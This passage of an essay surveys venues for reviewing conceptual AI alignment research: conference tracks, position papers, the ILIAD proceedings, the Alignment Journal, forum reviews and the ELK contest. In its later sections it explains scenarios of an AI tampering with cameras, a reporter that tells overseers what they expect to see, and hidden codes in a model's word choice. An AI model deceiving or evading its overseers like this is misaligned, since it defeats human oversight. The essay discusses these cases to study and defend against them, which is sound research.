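*40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 106 papers in the 2026 alignment track. About nine appear from their titles to be mainly theoretical, conceptual or about policy, though this count is rough because a title may not mention a paper's experiment or theorem. They include Aran Nayebi's use of complexity theory to analyze barriers to alignment, and Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard's comparison of conceptions of intelligence. Many of the other titles refer to a benchmark, a training method or an attack on a model's safeguards.

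Papers without experiments could therefore probably get in, but public figures don't show how hard it was. AAAI (2026) reports in its introduction to the proceedings that the main track received nearly 29,000 submissions, of which about 23,000 remained under review after compliance checks, but it gives no submission figure for the alignment track. Reviewers accepted conceptual papers at the same rate as the rest if those papers made up about 8% of the submissions, but were much harder on them if they made up 30%.

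The dblp list also includes papers on Chinese essay writing, colour perception in vision-language models, the realism of 3D shapes and the diagnosis of melanoma. Their titles do not make clear how they relate to a central problem of AI safety, although the papers may explain it. "Alignment" in machine learning can mean almost any kind of match, such as between a model's scores and human ratings. Reviewers may have applied the relevance criterion loosely, which would be a weakness of the ordinary standard, since it is better suited to checking whether a result holds than whether it matters for alignment.

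For 2027, AAAI kept the four criteria word for word and added a fifth, "Empirical and infrastructural contribution", which covers whether a paper offers a rigorous measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on. The call has no matching criterion for a theorem or an argument. The call does not specify how reviewers should weigh the criteria, so the fifth may be an extra way to earn credit rather than a requirement. Even so, a conceptual paper can now do badly on two criteria instead of one.

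The new call also reflects some doubt about experiments, since its topics now include how to know that an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure, and what happens when AI systems recognise that they are being tested. AAAI scheduled its decisions for 30 November 2026, which is too recent to show how conceptual papers fared under the new criteria.

### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

Some large conferences also accept papers that rest on argument alone. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) invited papers for a new track with separate review criteria. NeurIPS added a similar track in 2025, and its chairs said in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025) that they wanted researchers to discuss how their methods might affect science and the world. These tracks became more important to authors when arXiv began requiring peer review before posting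 computer science position papers.

ICML told reviewers for its 2026 track that they need not agree with a paper. They were to judge whether it stated a clear position, supported it with reasoning and evidence, showed why it mattered, and was likely to start a constructive discussion. They also considered its writing, its use of earlier work and the practical steps it recommended. Authors had to answer at least one credible opposing view in the main text. ICML required positions to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", but did not explain how a reviewer should decide whether a recommendation is falsifiable.

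Alignment papers have done reasonably well under these rules. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists 73 accepted position papers, including *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, and papers on antifragile AI safety and on the data used for alignment. The 2026 papers include *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) lists among its contributions. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won ICML's *Outstanding Position Paper Award* that year for arguing that governments and others can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation.

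The award provides a little evidence that experts can judge arguments consistently. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two chairs of the position track independently assessed the nominated papers and produced nearly identical rankings. But there were only two judges, and they ranked papers that others had already selected as unusually good. The chairs of the NeurIPS track were less confident about judging the whole pool. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) calls the track's criteria "more subjective than the community is used to".

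The NeurIPS track was also very selective. It received 657 submissions in 2025, and the chairs desk-rejected 140. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and the track accepted 40 of them, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). By comparison, ICML's main track accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or about 27% (ICML, 2026). NeurIPS deliberately accepted few papers so that it could give each one more attention. It rejected some papers of "high technical merit" partly because they required specialised expertise, as much alignment theory would.

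Reviewing went badly in that first year. About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, according to NeurIPS (2026), and the organisers had to find many replacements at short notice. Authors could complete a survey about their reviews but could not discuss them with the reviewers. For 2026, NeurIPS restored that discussion and began recruiting reviewers from a pool shared with its other tracks, partly because many people had seen a bias against technical topics. NeurIPS (2026) later reported that the track received 969 submissions.

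The 2026 call puts more weight on the quality of the argument. NeurIPS accepts support from reasoning, experiments or analysis of earlier literature, but warns that a position's urgency or importance does not excuse a weak argument. This matters especially in alignment, where an author can easily treat the size of a danger as evidence for a particular remedy.

ICML and NeurIPS did not design their position paper tracks for new methods. ICML sends papers arguing that "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm" to its main track. In 2025 NeurIPS allowed arguments for a research direction but "not a particular algorithm or solution", and Engelhardt and Gorman desk-rejected many papers that urged readers to adopt the authors' own technique. A position paper could therefore argue that AI companies should study debate, and a research agenda could fit the track well. A paper that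 sets out a new debate protocol or a design like Scientist AI would belong in the main track, where reviewers may mark it down for lacking an evaluation.

### Whether benchmarks reward the wrong work

A common objection to the ordinary standard is that it favours quick gains. A benchmark is a fixed test that lets researchers compare methods by score, and an author who needs a better score has good reason to choose a problem where scores are easy to raise. Work on AI systems that do not yet exist will then tend to lose out to small improvements in current ones.

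A higher score may not even be progress. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, another position paper that ICML accepted for 2026, Jha, Švarc and Bagiński argue that a technique can advance alignment in one sense of the word while setting it back in another. They ask researchers to distinguish alignment from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure. A paper could earn a high mark for evaluation by improving a proxy that has little to do with the danger its author has in mind.

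The best reply is that reviewers can demand evidence without demanding benchmark scores. Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez makes this case in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, also accepted by ICML. He criticises both the pursuit of benchmark scores and idealised theory that does not carry over to modern systems. He argues that researchers should value an idea for the patterns of behaviour it predicts in real models, and design experiments to look for those patterns. Such experiments can be small enough for researchers with modest resources.

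Langosco and colleagues' coin game is an experiment of this kind, and it set no benchmark records. Reviewers of other conceptual papers could likewise ask for the smallest experiment that might produce evidence against the proposal, or for a proof if the proposal can't be tested on any current system.

However, the coin experiment came three years after *Risks from Learned Optimization*, so a venue that required the experiment first would have rejected the paper. Defenders of the standard can answer that the paper circulated anyway, and that a conference decides only which work to endorse. But researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so a venue that refuses to endorse conceptual work also discourages people from doing it.

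## The case for a journal run by alignment researchers

If ordinary venues will not endorse conceptual work, alignment researchers could set up a journal or proceedings whose editors and reviewers are mostly alignment researchers. It could accept a good argument without waiting three years for an experiment to test it, and the author would have a publication to show an employer.

The 2021 forum post that called *Risks from Learned Optimization* a hard sell for traditional venues also proposed a journal run by alignment researchers. The post's author thought these researchers got feedback that was either shallow or hidden. Comments on the Alignment Forum rarely went as deep as a referee's report, and conference reviewers presumably focused on a paper's short-term relevance to machine learning. Thorough criticism from people who knew the subject appeared only in private Google documents.

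Under the proposal, editors from the main alignment groups would send each paper to reviewers, including at least one from a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their work could help align AI. The journal would publish the reviews and name the reviewers, since people in such a small field could usually guess who they were.

### What the critics said in 2021

Most of the longer replies were sceptical. One commenter said that existing outlets already allowed robust peer review. Computer scientists post a preprint, present it at a conference and build on one another's work within months, while a journal article is often a year or more out of date when it appears. The proposal's author answered that alignment researchers would still post preprints first, so a slow journal would delay only the certification. He also doubted that reviewers needed two months, because he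 said they all do the work in the last week.

Others worried about prestige. A journal helps a young field mainly by certifying its work, and certification by an obscure journal may be worse than none. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as probably not worth reading. Another pointed out that the big conferences were becoming more open to safety papers, with new keywords for them and more sympathetic reviewers. He admitted that work like debate was still very hard to publish. He guessed that a journal would start to make sense in one and a half to three years, once conferences were rejecting many good papers and more alignment researchers held senior university posts.

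He was right about the conferences, as AAAI's alignment track and the position paper tracks show. These tracks make it harder to argue that ordinary venues exclude alignment work. But a new protocol or conceptual design with no evaluation still fits badly in either kind of track, and a specialist journal would have to fill that gap.

One commenter raised a more basic doubt about whether peer review helps authors at all. The commenter, who had a few physics publications, could remember only one useful remark from a referee, which pointed out a typo in an equation.

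### Who is competent to review

The best argument for a specialist venue is that few people in a conference's reviewing pool have the knowledge to judge foundational alignment papers. These papers draw on decision theory, learning theory, complexity theory and philosophy, and a reviewer also has to understand why the problem matters for AI. Schwarz could criticize functional decision theory in detail because he works on decision theory. The flaw in the main theorem on prover-estimator debate became known only when three mathematicians worked through the proof.

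Conferences struggle to find reviewers who know a paper's topic. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which reviewed papers on a conference timetable until this autumn, explained that assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. It now takes submissions all year, so that editors who know a topic can pick reviewers who also know it. A mainstream venue has therefore confirmed the complaint about reviewers' expertise, but it has also shown that a venue can fix the problem without being run by alignment researchers.

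In *An Alignment Journal*, their April 2026 plan for a new journal, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues find a different fault with each existing venue. Traditional journals cover the right disciplines but often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Workshops filter submissions poorly. A few popular papers get deep scrutiny on forums, but the rest may get no expert attention.

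The other argument for such a journal is that it could use different review criteria. A reviewer who has to ask whether an evaluation proves a method's utility can say little about a formal framework. Alignment researchers could instead ask whether the framework's definitions fit the problem.

A journal might also correct some of the field's bad habits. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an account by the organisers of an earlier experiment in alignment publishing, concedes that there is substantial truth in some academics' complaints that alignment work reinvents old ideas, neglects earlier literature and avoids its strongest critics. Schwarz, for example, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had missed similar theories by Fisher and Gauthier. A referee can require an author to read such work before publication, whereas a forum commenter can only suggest it.

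### Nine papers in eight months

The experiment began at ILIAD, a theoretical alignment conference of about 120 people held in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organisers reviewed papers from the conference and released nine of them as the first issue of its proceedings. They were pleased with the quality and with getting enough submissions, which had been their main worry.

The reviewing took more than eight months, though the organisers thought it should take two at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it harder than expected to hold papers to a consistent standard.

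The ILIAD proceedings, the first specialist venue, had the same problem that a specialist venue is supposed to solve, because some papers went to reviewers who lacked the expertise to judge them. Reviewers can all care about alignment and still know nothing about the mathematics in a paper. An editor has to match each paper with someone who understands it, and the proceedings were never the main job of ILIAD's organisers.

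These were beginners' mistakes, which the organisers reported frankly, and nine papers are too few to show that the idea is bad. Still, the mistakes suggest that much of a specialist venue's value depends on routine editorial work.

### What ODYSSEY changed

The second issue accompanied the 2025 conference, called ODYSSEY. According to the plan in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the public would be able to see submissions during review, and anyone could send the editor an unsolicited report. The organisers aimed to finish within two months. They said they would rather review an unusual paper imperfectly than leave it with no review anywhere.

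They also offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper to appear beside the author's abstract. Riedel and colleagues put the total at roughly $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each.

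The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. That might mean that an editor should pay for the whole exchange, not just the first report. It might equally mean that reviewers had been prompt because of the conference deadline. When Riedel and colleagues wrote, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments, so ODYSSEY provides little evidence on whether paying reviewers improves their reviews.

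The reviewer abstracts give readers something more concrete. One of them, by Daniel Herrmann, covers Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, a paper on updateless decision theory. This theory, which is closely related to functional decision theory, tells an agent to follow whatever policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski wanted to know when an agent that follows the theory would trust it, meaning that the agent would have no reason to rewrite itself to follow a different theory.

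Herrmann thinks Demski's definition of a fair decision problem may be the more significant contribution. If a problem punishes agents for something other than the decisions they make, it seems unfair to hold the result against their decision theory. Schwarz had raised the same difficulty about functional decision theory. To address it, Demski divides the world into an agent's interior, its boundary and its environment, and states conditions on how the agent can communicate with itself.

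Herrmann next explains the two main theorems. Loosely, the first is that in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice will never strictly prefer to modify itself. The second gives conditions under which that expectation is self-fulfilling.

Herrmann then warns that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. The framework assumes that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. It also makes no distinction between two agents who see different things and one agent who might have seen either. This suits updateless theories but not their rivals, so the framework is of limited use for deciding between them. Herrmann adds that Demski is open about this.

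Readers learn far more from Herrmann's abstract than from the word "accepted", because Herrmann separates what Demski proved from what Demski assumed and says who would benefit from reading the paper. The instructions encouraged this by telling reviewers to avoid overall verdicts and to describe a weakness explicitly instead of calling something weak. But Riedel and colleagues chose which three abstracts to publish as illustrations, so other reviewers may have been less careful.

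The journal eLife already does something similar in biology and medicine. It publishes every paper it sends for review, along with the reviewers' comments and a short assessment of how significant the findings are and how strong the evidence is. Reviewer abstracts, by contrast, accompany only accepted papers, which leaves out the rejected ones, where a specialist's explanation would be most revealing.

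### How the Alignment Journal works

Several people behind ILIAD later founded the Alignment Journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Authors had previously needed an invitation to submit.

Eight senior editors control the journal's scholarly decisions. They include Vanessa Kosoy, who co-invented infra-Bayesianism; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-chaired AAAI's alignment track; the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe; and the philosopher Seth Lazar. For each paper, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who finds the reviewers and runs the discussion. Seven others advise on strategy and do not normally handle papers. They include Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two of the three inventors of debate, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI.

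Riedel and colleagues expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 for a review. One payment schedule they sketched starts with $100 plus $20 a page. An excellent review doubles that sum, each week ahead of a four-week deadline adds $100, and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

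They thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also listed ways the payments could backfire. Money might crowd out the sense of duty that makes people review now, or an editor might pay friends too generously. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including most government employees and foreign students on education visas. The journal planned to let them name a charity instead, which is a weaker incentive.

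Reviewers know who wrote the paper. Riedel and colleagues consider it hopeless to hide authors' names when most papers are already online as preprints. Authors don't learn who their reviewers are until the paper is accepted, when the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default. The journal lists papers on its website while they are under review, and anyone can volunteer to review one, subject to an editor's approval. Editors can also use AI tools to look for reviewers.

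When the Alignment Journal opened, its home page listed four papers under review and none published. According to the page, the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a "review summary" (formerly called a reviewer abstract) with every paper.

Three of the four papers are mathematical. One works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even though no single reviewer can be trusted. Another finds conditions under which optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe. The third extends a theorem that any sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its world. The fourth paper, a self-described "anti-literature review", covers the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including debate and Scientist AI.

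These four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two of the papers had none. That is understandable on a journal's first day of open submissions. But the organisers eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, and they won't manage that unless they can find reviewers quickly.

### Correct, insightful and valuable

The journal's main criteria are correctness, insight and value, which roughly match the questions of whether a paper is correct, relevant and worth pursuing.

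A paper counts as correct only if its claims are "worthy of belief". Its proofs must be valid and its arguments sound, and it must state caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires, in the abstract if necessary. A referee applying this rule to the 2018 debate paper could have accepted the theorem but asked for the abstract to state that it assumes unlimited computing power. A bolder claim, that debate would keep a powerful AI honest, would have failed. Under this rule, a referee can accept a promising but doubtful idea only if its author claims no more than the argument supports.

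To meet the insight criterion, a paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is generally not enough. To meet the value criterion, it must currently be the most worthwhile thing to read for at least a few alignment researchers.

How demanding this last requirement is depends largely on who applies it. A specialist in infra-Bayesianism may well find the latest paper on the subject the most valuable thing to read, and an outsider who finds the whole programme fruitless cannot easily object, because the paper need only be valuable to some researchers. Reviewers may also disagree more about value than about soundness. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review* (Krummel, 2026) reports a trial with 162 reviews in which reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, and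 the quality scores were more consistent. The study appeared in a biology journal, but there is no obvious reason to expect alignment researchers to agree any better about the importance of work whose uses lie in the future.

The editors also want a submission to make a claim that would still matter if every specific model, dataset and benchmark were removed. Their examples include theorems, formal frameworks, protocols with an analysed guarantee and any conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong".

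That phrase excludes arguments worded so loosely that their authors can reinterpret them to escape any objection. "Debate will help people supervise AI" is too loose until somebody says which judges, debaters and questions it covers. Irving and colleagues' claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is much more precise, so Barnes and Christiano could look for lies that were hard to refute, and they found some without training any AI. The editors let reviewers decide how much precision is enough, much as ICML does when it asks for falsifiable positions.

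Barnes and Christiano's finding is also the kind of negative result the editors say they want more of. They invite counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, and accounts of failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the author can explain the failure. Reviewers at an ordinary venue would struggle to see a failed formalisation as a contribution, though it could save another theorist a year of work.

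Editors reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, whereas AAAI's policy for 2027 gives credit for a dataset or benchmark. They also reject "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". A list of open problems like UK AISI's would probably be rejected for this reason, but an agenda built around a new theorem might be sent for review.

The exclusion makes sense for a journal that certifies claims, but it means a specialist journal would help some untested proposals much more than others. Theorems, frameworks and protocols would benefit most. A conceptual design would need to contain an argument that a critic could refute, and agendas may do better in the position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS.

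### Insiders judging insiders

A commenter warned in 2021 that a separate journal could isolate alignment from the rest of AI research, and that objection still applies. Its reviewers might then share assumptions that an outsider would question. Summerfield and colleagues made that complaint about research on scheming, where a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers.

The journal has some protection against this. Its editors want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and will typically invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author. Saxe and several other senior editors built their reputations in established academic fields. An adviser acting as ombudsman can hear complaints against editors.

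Yet the journal's stated purpose is to address the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. Its reviewers will presumably all accept that this is worth working on. They may be excellent at finding a gap in a proof about such an AI but less inclined to ask whether the AI it assumes resembles anything people will build.

Expertise can create a conflict of interest. The people best able to judge a paper on infra-Bayesianism are Kosoy and those who have worked with her. For debate, they are mostly Irving, Christiano and their co-authors. An editor may have to use reviewers whose own reputations rise with the research programme's, because excluding everyone with a stake in a small programme may leave nobody who understands it. Letting people volunteer to review could widen the pool, but those who volunteer for an obscure paper are likely to be strongly for or against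 it already.

The rules on naming reviewers help with only half of this. A reviewer who approves a friend's weak paper will usually be named on it, but one who unfairly rejects a rival's paper stays anonymous, as Riedel and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers whose paper is rejected may publish the review discussion, but most will probably prefer to revise the paper quietly and submit it elsewhere.

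Authors also have some power over the reviewer abstract. They don't have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree with the reviewers on its wording. An editor who has already spent $3,000 on reviews therefore has a reason to soften it. This arrangement caused very little conflict at ODYSSEY, which may mean that the abstracts were fair or that reviewers held back criticism.

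The same people are also connected financially. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the journal's first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The journal's parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship, so an author, a reviewer and the journal could all depend on one organisation. Reviewers in that position might hesitate to call a line of research worthless if their funders like it. In April the journal had still not decided on a conflict-of-interest policy.

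The organisers have at least considered some of these pressures. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support to make certain kinds of paper more prestigious. One organiser replied that accepting it was probably not worth the risk of bias, or of appearing biased. He was more open to personal donations from those companies' employees. Shared backers are not unique to this journal, since alignment researchers also sit on the committees of ordinary conferences, but a large conference has many more reviewers from outside that group.

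### Speculative philosophy

The hardest test for a specialist venue is the work that reviewers at ordinary venues find hardest to judge. After the journal was first announced, a reader asked whether it would accept very abstract philosophy, including ideas that were not yet clear even to their author. He thought that most of the key questions about aligning highly capable AI are philosophical and lack basic concepts, and that progress on them therefore mattered most.

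An organiser replied that he was sympathetic but uneasy. He said the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He also thought that publishing work judged by less objective standards was dangerous for a new journal in a technical subject: "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and he asked for a list of philosophical papers that could serve as models.

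The editors later published a scope that welcomes moral philosophy and decision theory, and Lazar's presence on the board should help. Submissions must still make an argument precise enough to be wrong, and the reader's half-formed ideas are not that precise. The organisers worry about seeming to lack rigour, as do conference reviewers who ask for an experiment, and the pressure is greater at a new journal with no reputation than at NeurIPS. For now, researchers who are still working out what they mean will have to do so on the forums.

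## The case for open criticism on forums and in contests

Many alignment researchers defend open criticism, in which work is posted without having to be accepted first and anyone informed enough to respond can comment on it publicly. They argue that this is faster than confidential review and often goes deeper, and they see forums as more than a place for ideas that aren't ready for a journal.

The developers of the Alignment Forum built it on the argument for open criticism. It officially launched on 29 October 2018 and replaced a smaller forum for agent foundations, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. In their launch FAQ, the developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they now expected an online forum to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

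Open criticism can be faster than peer review. A post appears at once, and a critic can answer it the same day. The AI researcher Sebastian Farquhar wrote that about four months counts as a good turnaround at peer-reviewed venues, and he listed this among the reasons alignment researchers avoid them.

Open criticism may also go deeper than peer review. An editor has to guess in advance who will see the flaw in a paper, whereas on a forum that person can volunteer. This matters more for untested proposals than for experiments, because a critic needs no laboratory and one good counterexample can be enough to expose the flaw. Readers can also see the author's reply and judge whether it answers the objection.

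### How the Alignment Forum and the LessWrong Review select work

The Alignment Forum is only partly open, because non-members need approval to post there. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see a person's work.

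When administrators reject a non-member's submission, they give at least one sentence of explanation. Anyone can discuss the post on LessWrong while a decision is pending, and the administrators can take that discussion into account. At a journal, the public can usually respond only after the decision.

The forum's developers asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4, and new machine learning research averaged 4.2. Theorists therefore had reason to feel welcome on the forum, and they did not face the problem of a NeurIPS author whose reviewers are looking for an evaluation.

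In the yearly LessWrong Review, users reassess posts from an earlier year. They nominate posts and cast preliminary votes, then review the nominated posts and vote again. The EA Forum copied the format to reassess its first decade, asking which ideas had held up and influenced action.

Hindsight is especially useful for work that had no experiments when it appeared. Someone reviewing the original debate proposal in 2020, for example, could have taken obfuscated arguments into account. But a review that arrives a year or more late can't stop people from building on a mistake in the meantime.

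### The attempt to write full reviews in 2021

Votes and comments still fall well short of a referee's report. On 16 February 2021, Adam Shimi announced in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would try to write full reviews of Alignment Forum posts. They hoped to learn enough to draft guidelines for an official review process, and asked readers which posts to review.

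Some answers showed that existing feedback was patchy. One author nominated a speculative post of his because it had never received any feedback. Another nominated his summary of a published paper, which few people had noticed. John Wentworth, whose answer got the most votes, wanted authors to be able to invite an all-out attack on ideas they felt sure of, so that a post that survived would earn more trust.

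The first post they reviewed was Daniel Kokotajlo's argument about when transformative AI will arrive. It proposed no alignment method, but like untested alignment proposals, it relied on reasoning without experiments. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that developers had a trillion times more computing power than in 2020 and no new ideas. He described several systems they could build, and asked how likely it was that at least one would transform the world. Ajeya Cotra's forecast implied about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that a reader who said 80%, but otherwise kept the shape of Cotra's forecast, should expect transformative AI by the late 2030s.

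Shimi, Collman and Perret's *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021) found the systems imagined in Kokotajlo's post worrying, but objected that the post's relevance depended on getting a trillion times more computing power soon, an assumption he had not defended. Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. He argued that if a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough, a millionfold increase was also more likely to be enough than people had thought.

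Shimi admitted that he had misread a key sentence, but he thought the corrected argument had a gap, because learning that a project can be done for a trillion dollars is no reason to think it can be done for a million. Kokotajlo answered that when evidence rules out some possibilities, their probability should be shared among the rest in proportion to how likely each already was.

Another participant used two coins to show that this is not always right. Suppose a player scores 1 if the first coin is heads (a 50% chance), 2 if the first is tails and the second heads (25%), and 3 if both are tails (25%). If the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and sharing its 25% in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to about 67%. But the second coin has no bearing on the first, so the chance of a 1 is still 50% and the lost 25% all goes to a 2. Similarly, evidence about a trillionfold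 increase might have little bearing on a much smaller one. Kokotajlo conceded that the effect depended on a reader's other beliefs, though he still thought his post should shorten most readers' forecasts.

This exchange is good evidence in favour of forums. A confidential referee who misread a paper this badly might have got it rejected. Because the review was public, Kokotajlo could correct the error. The discussion then moved on to a real weakness, as he agreed that his post had not explained how to spread the probability over smaller increases. The review itself was less impressive, because its main objection was mistaken, as an organiser of the LessWrong Review later agreed. None of the reviewers had studied Cotra's report in detail either, although they thought the post's relevance might depend on it.

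Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*. Demski wanted an AI to learn norms from people even though no feedback is fully reliable, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. His main example was language, which people learn without a complete list of rules or a perfect teacher.

Perret objected that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach, since journalists and novelists follow different norms. He also thought a technical section belonged in a separate post, and that Demski should have argued that his requirements mattered for safety, which Demski did in a later post. Perret was not satisfied with any of Demski's suggested ways to stop the endless regress of feedback, but he did not count this against the agenda, because it was meant to describe open problems. A conference reviewer required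 to assess an evaluation could not easily have made that allowance.

Neither review includes the number of hours it took. Kokotajlo was the author who most clearly benefited, and most of the benefit came from the argument that followed the review.

### Whether a review should judge a project's worth

Both reviews judged whether the post achieved its aims and, separately, whether it mattered to the field. Alignment researchers disagree about how useful the second judgement is. The disagreement came up when a LessWrong administrator urged people to review alignment posts from 2021 and named several researchers who had told him the field needed more review.

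One of them replied that his view was more mixed. He wanted someone to check the details, but he expected reviewers to repeat familiar arguments about whether a line of work was worth doing. He compared a good review to debate, because it helps readers find weak points they would otherwise have to look for alone, as debate does for a judge. He doubted that forum commenters would check the details well, since they rarely engaged with them and often lacked the knowledge to assess a machine learning paper.

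Another commenter suggested splitting reviews into two parts, one on the work's importance and one on its details, and thought forum discussions had plenty of the first but little of the second. Others objected that a reviewer doesn't have to be better than the author, only prone to different mistakes. The sceptic accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

For an untested proposal, it is hard to separate judging the details from judging whether the proposal could work for real systems. Obfuscated arguments were at first a detail of how one debater could cheat, but they ended up casting doubt on whether debate could work for real systems. A reviewer who ignored the details or checked only the proof would have missed this.

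### Proposals and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, judges proposals by a method in which a single detail can be decisive. A builder proposes an algorithm for training an AI, and a breaker looks for any plausible story in which the algorithm eventually fails. If the breaker finds one, the builder has to change the algorithm or explain why the story is impossible.

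The story of failure need not be likely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano explains that he wants algorithms that would work even though nobody knows what future AI will look like. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he could think of no plausible story of serious failure. If the search failed, he expected it to reveal simple cases in which failure seemed inevitable, which would also be useful.

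The Alignment Research Center says its researchers can get through many ideas quickly because they can reject most algorithms on paper. It acknowledges that they may also reject a strategy that would work on real AI models, which may have some helpful structure that the imagined ones lack. The method is much better at finding reasons to doubt a proposal than at estimating how much to doubt it.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

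In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened this game to the public with a contest on a single problem. The problem came from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which described an AI that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions might tamper with the cameras, and the AI's predictions could take the tampering into account while the people watching saw nothing wrong.

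Holden Karnofsky, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, used the example of a diamond in a vault to explain the contest problem. An AI guards the diamond, and people want it to tell them truthfully whether a robber has taken the diamond, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state.

Two different reporters could do equally well in training. A "direct translator" reports what the internal state implies about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers match whenever people can check them, but differ when a robber has fooled the cameras. Contestants had to find a training method that would produce the direct translator.

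Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the imagined situations in which earlier ideas had failed. For example, the human simulator might be far simpler than the direct translator. An entry won between $5,000 and $50,000 if it could handle every known counterexample, so that a critic would have to assume something new to defeat it. If several people submitted a similar idea, the organisers could post a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to handle it too.

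The first round of the ELK contest covered 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight people shared $70,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. The organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the full $50,000.

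Sam Marks won with a proposal to require the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. He tries repeatedly, raising the screen faster each time. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames. The human simulator's answer is "gone" for the first nine attempts, then jumps to "safe" on the tenth. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth, because the world is almost the same in both. A training method could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predicting AI's internal state has barely changed.

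The counterexample is an AI that describes the world to itself in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but may completely change what it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly all the time, and the penalty could favour the human simulator. Requiring the AI to use a smoother internal description did not solve this, because the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere very different a few seconds later. The organisers could not find a version of continuity that avoided the problem.

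Marks still won a prize because this counterexample required a new assumption. Other contestants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers helped a second AI with a task. These entries received only an honourable mention if a human simulator could cheat simply by hiding a code in its choice of words. Entries that prevented this won prizes, because the breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts that people couldn't check.

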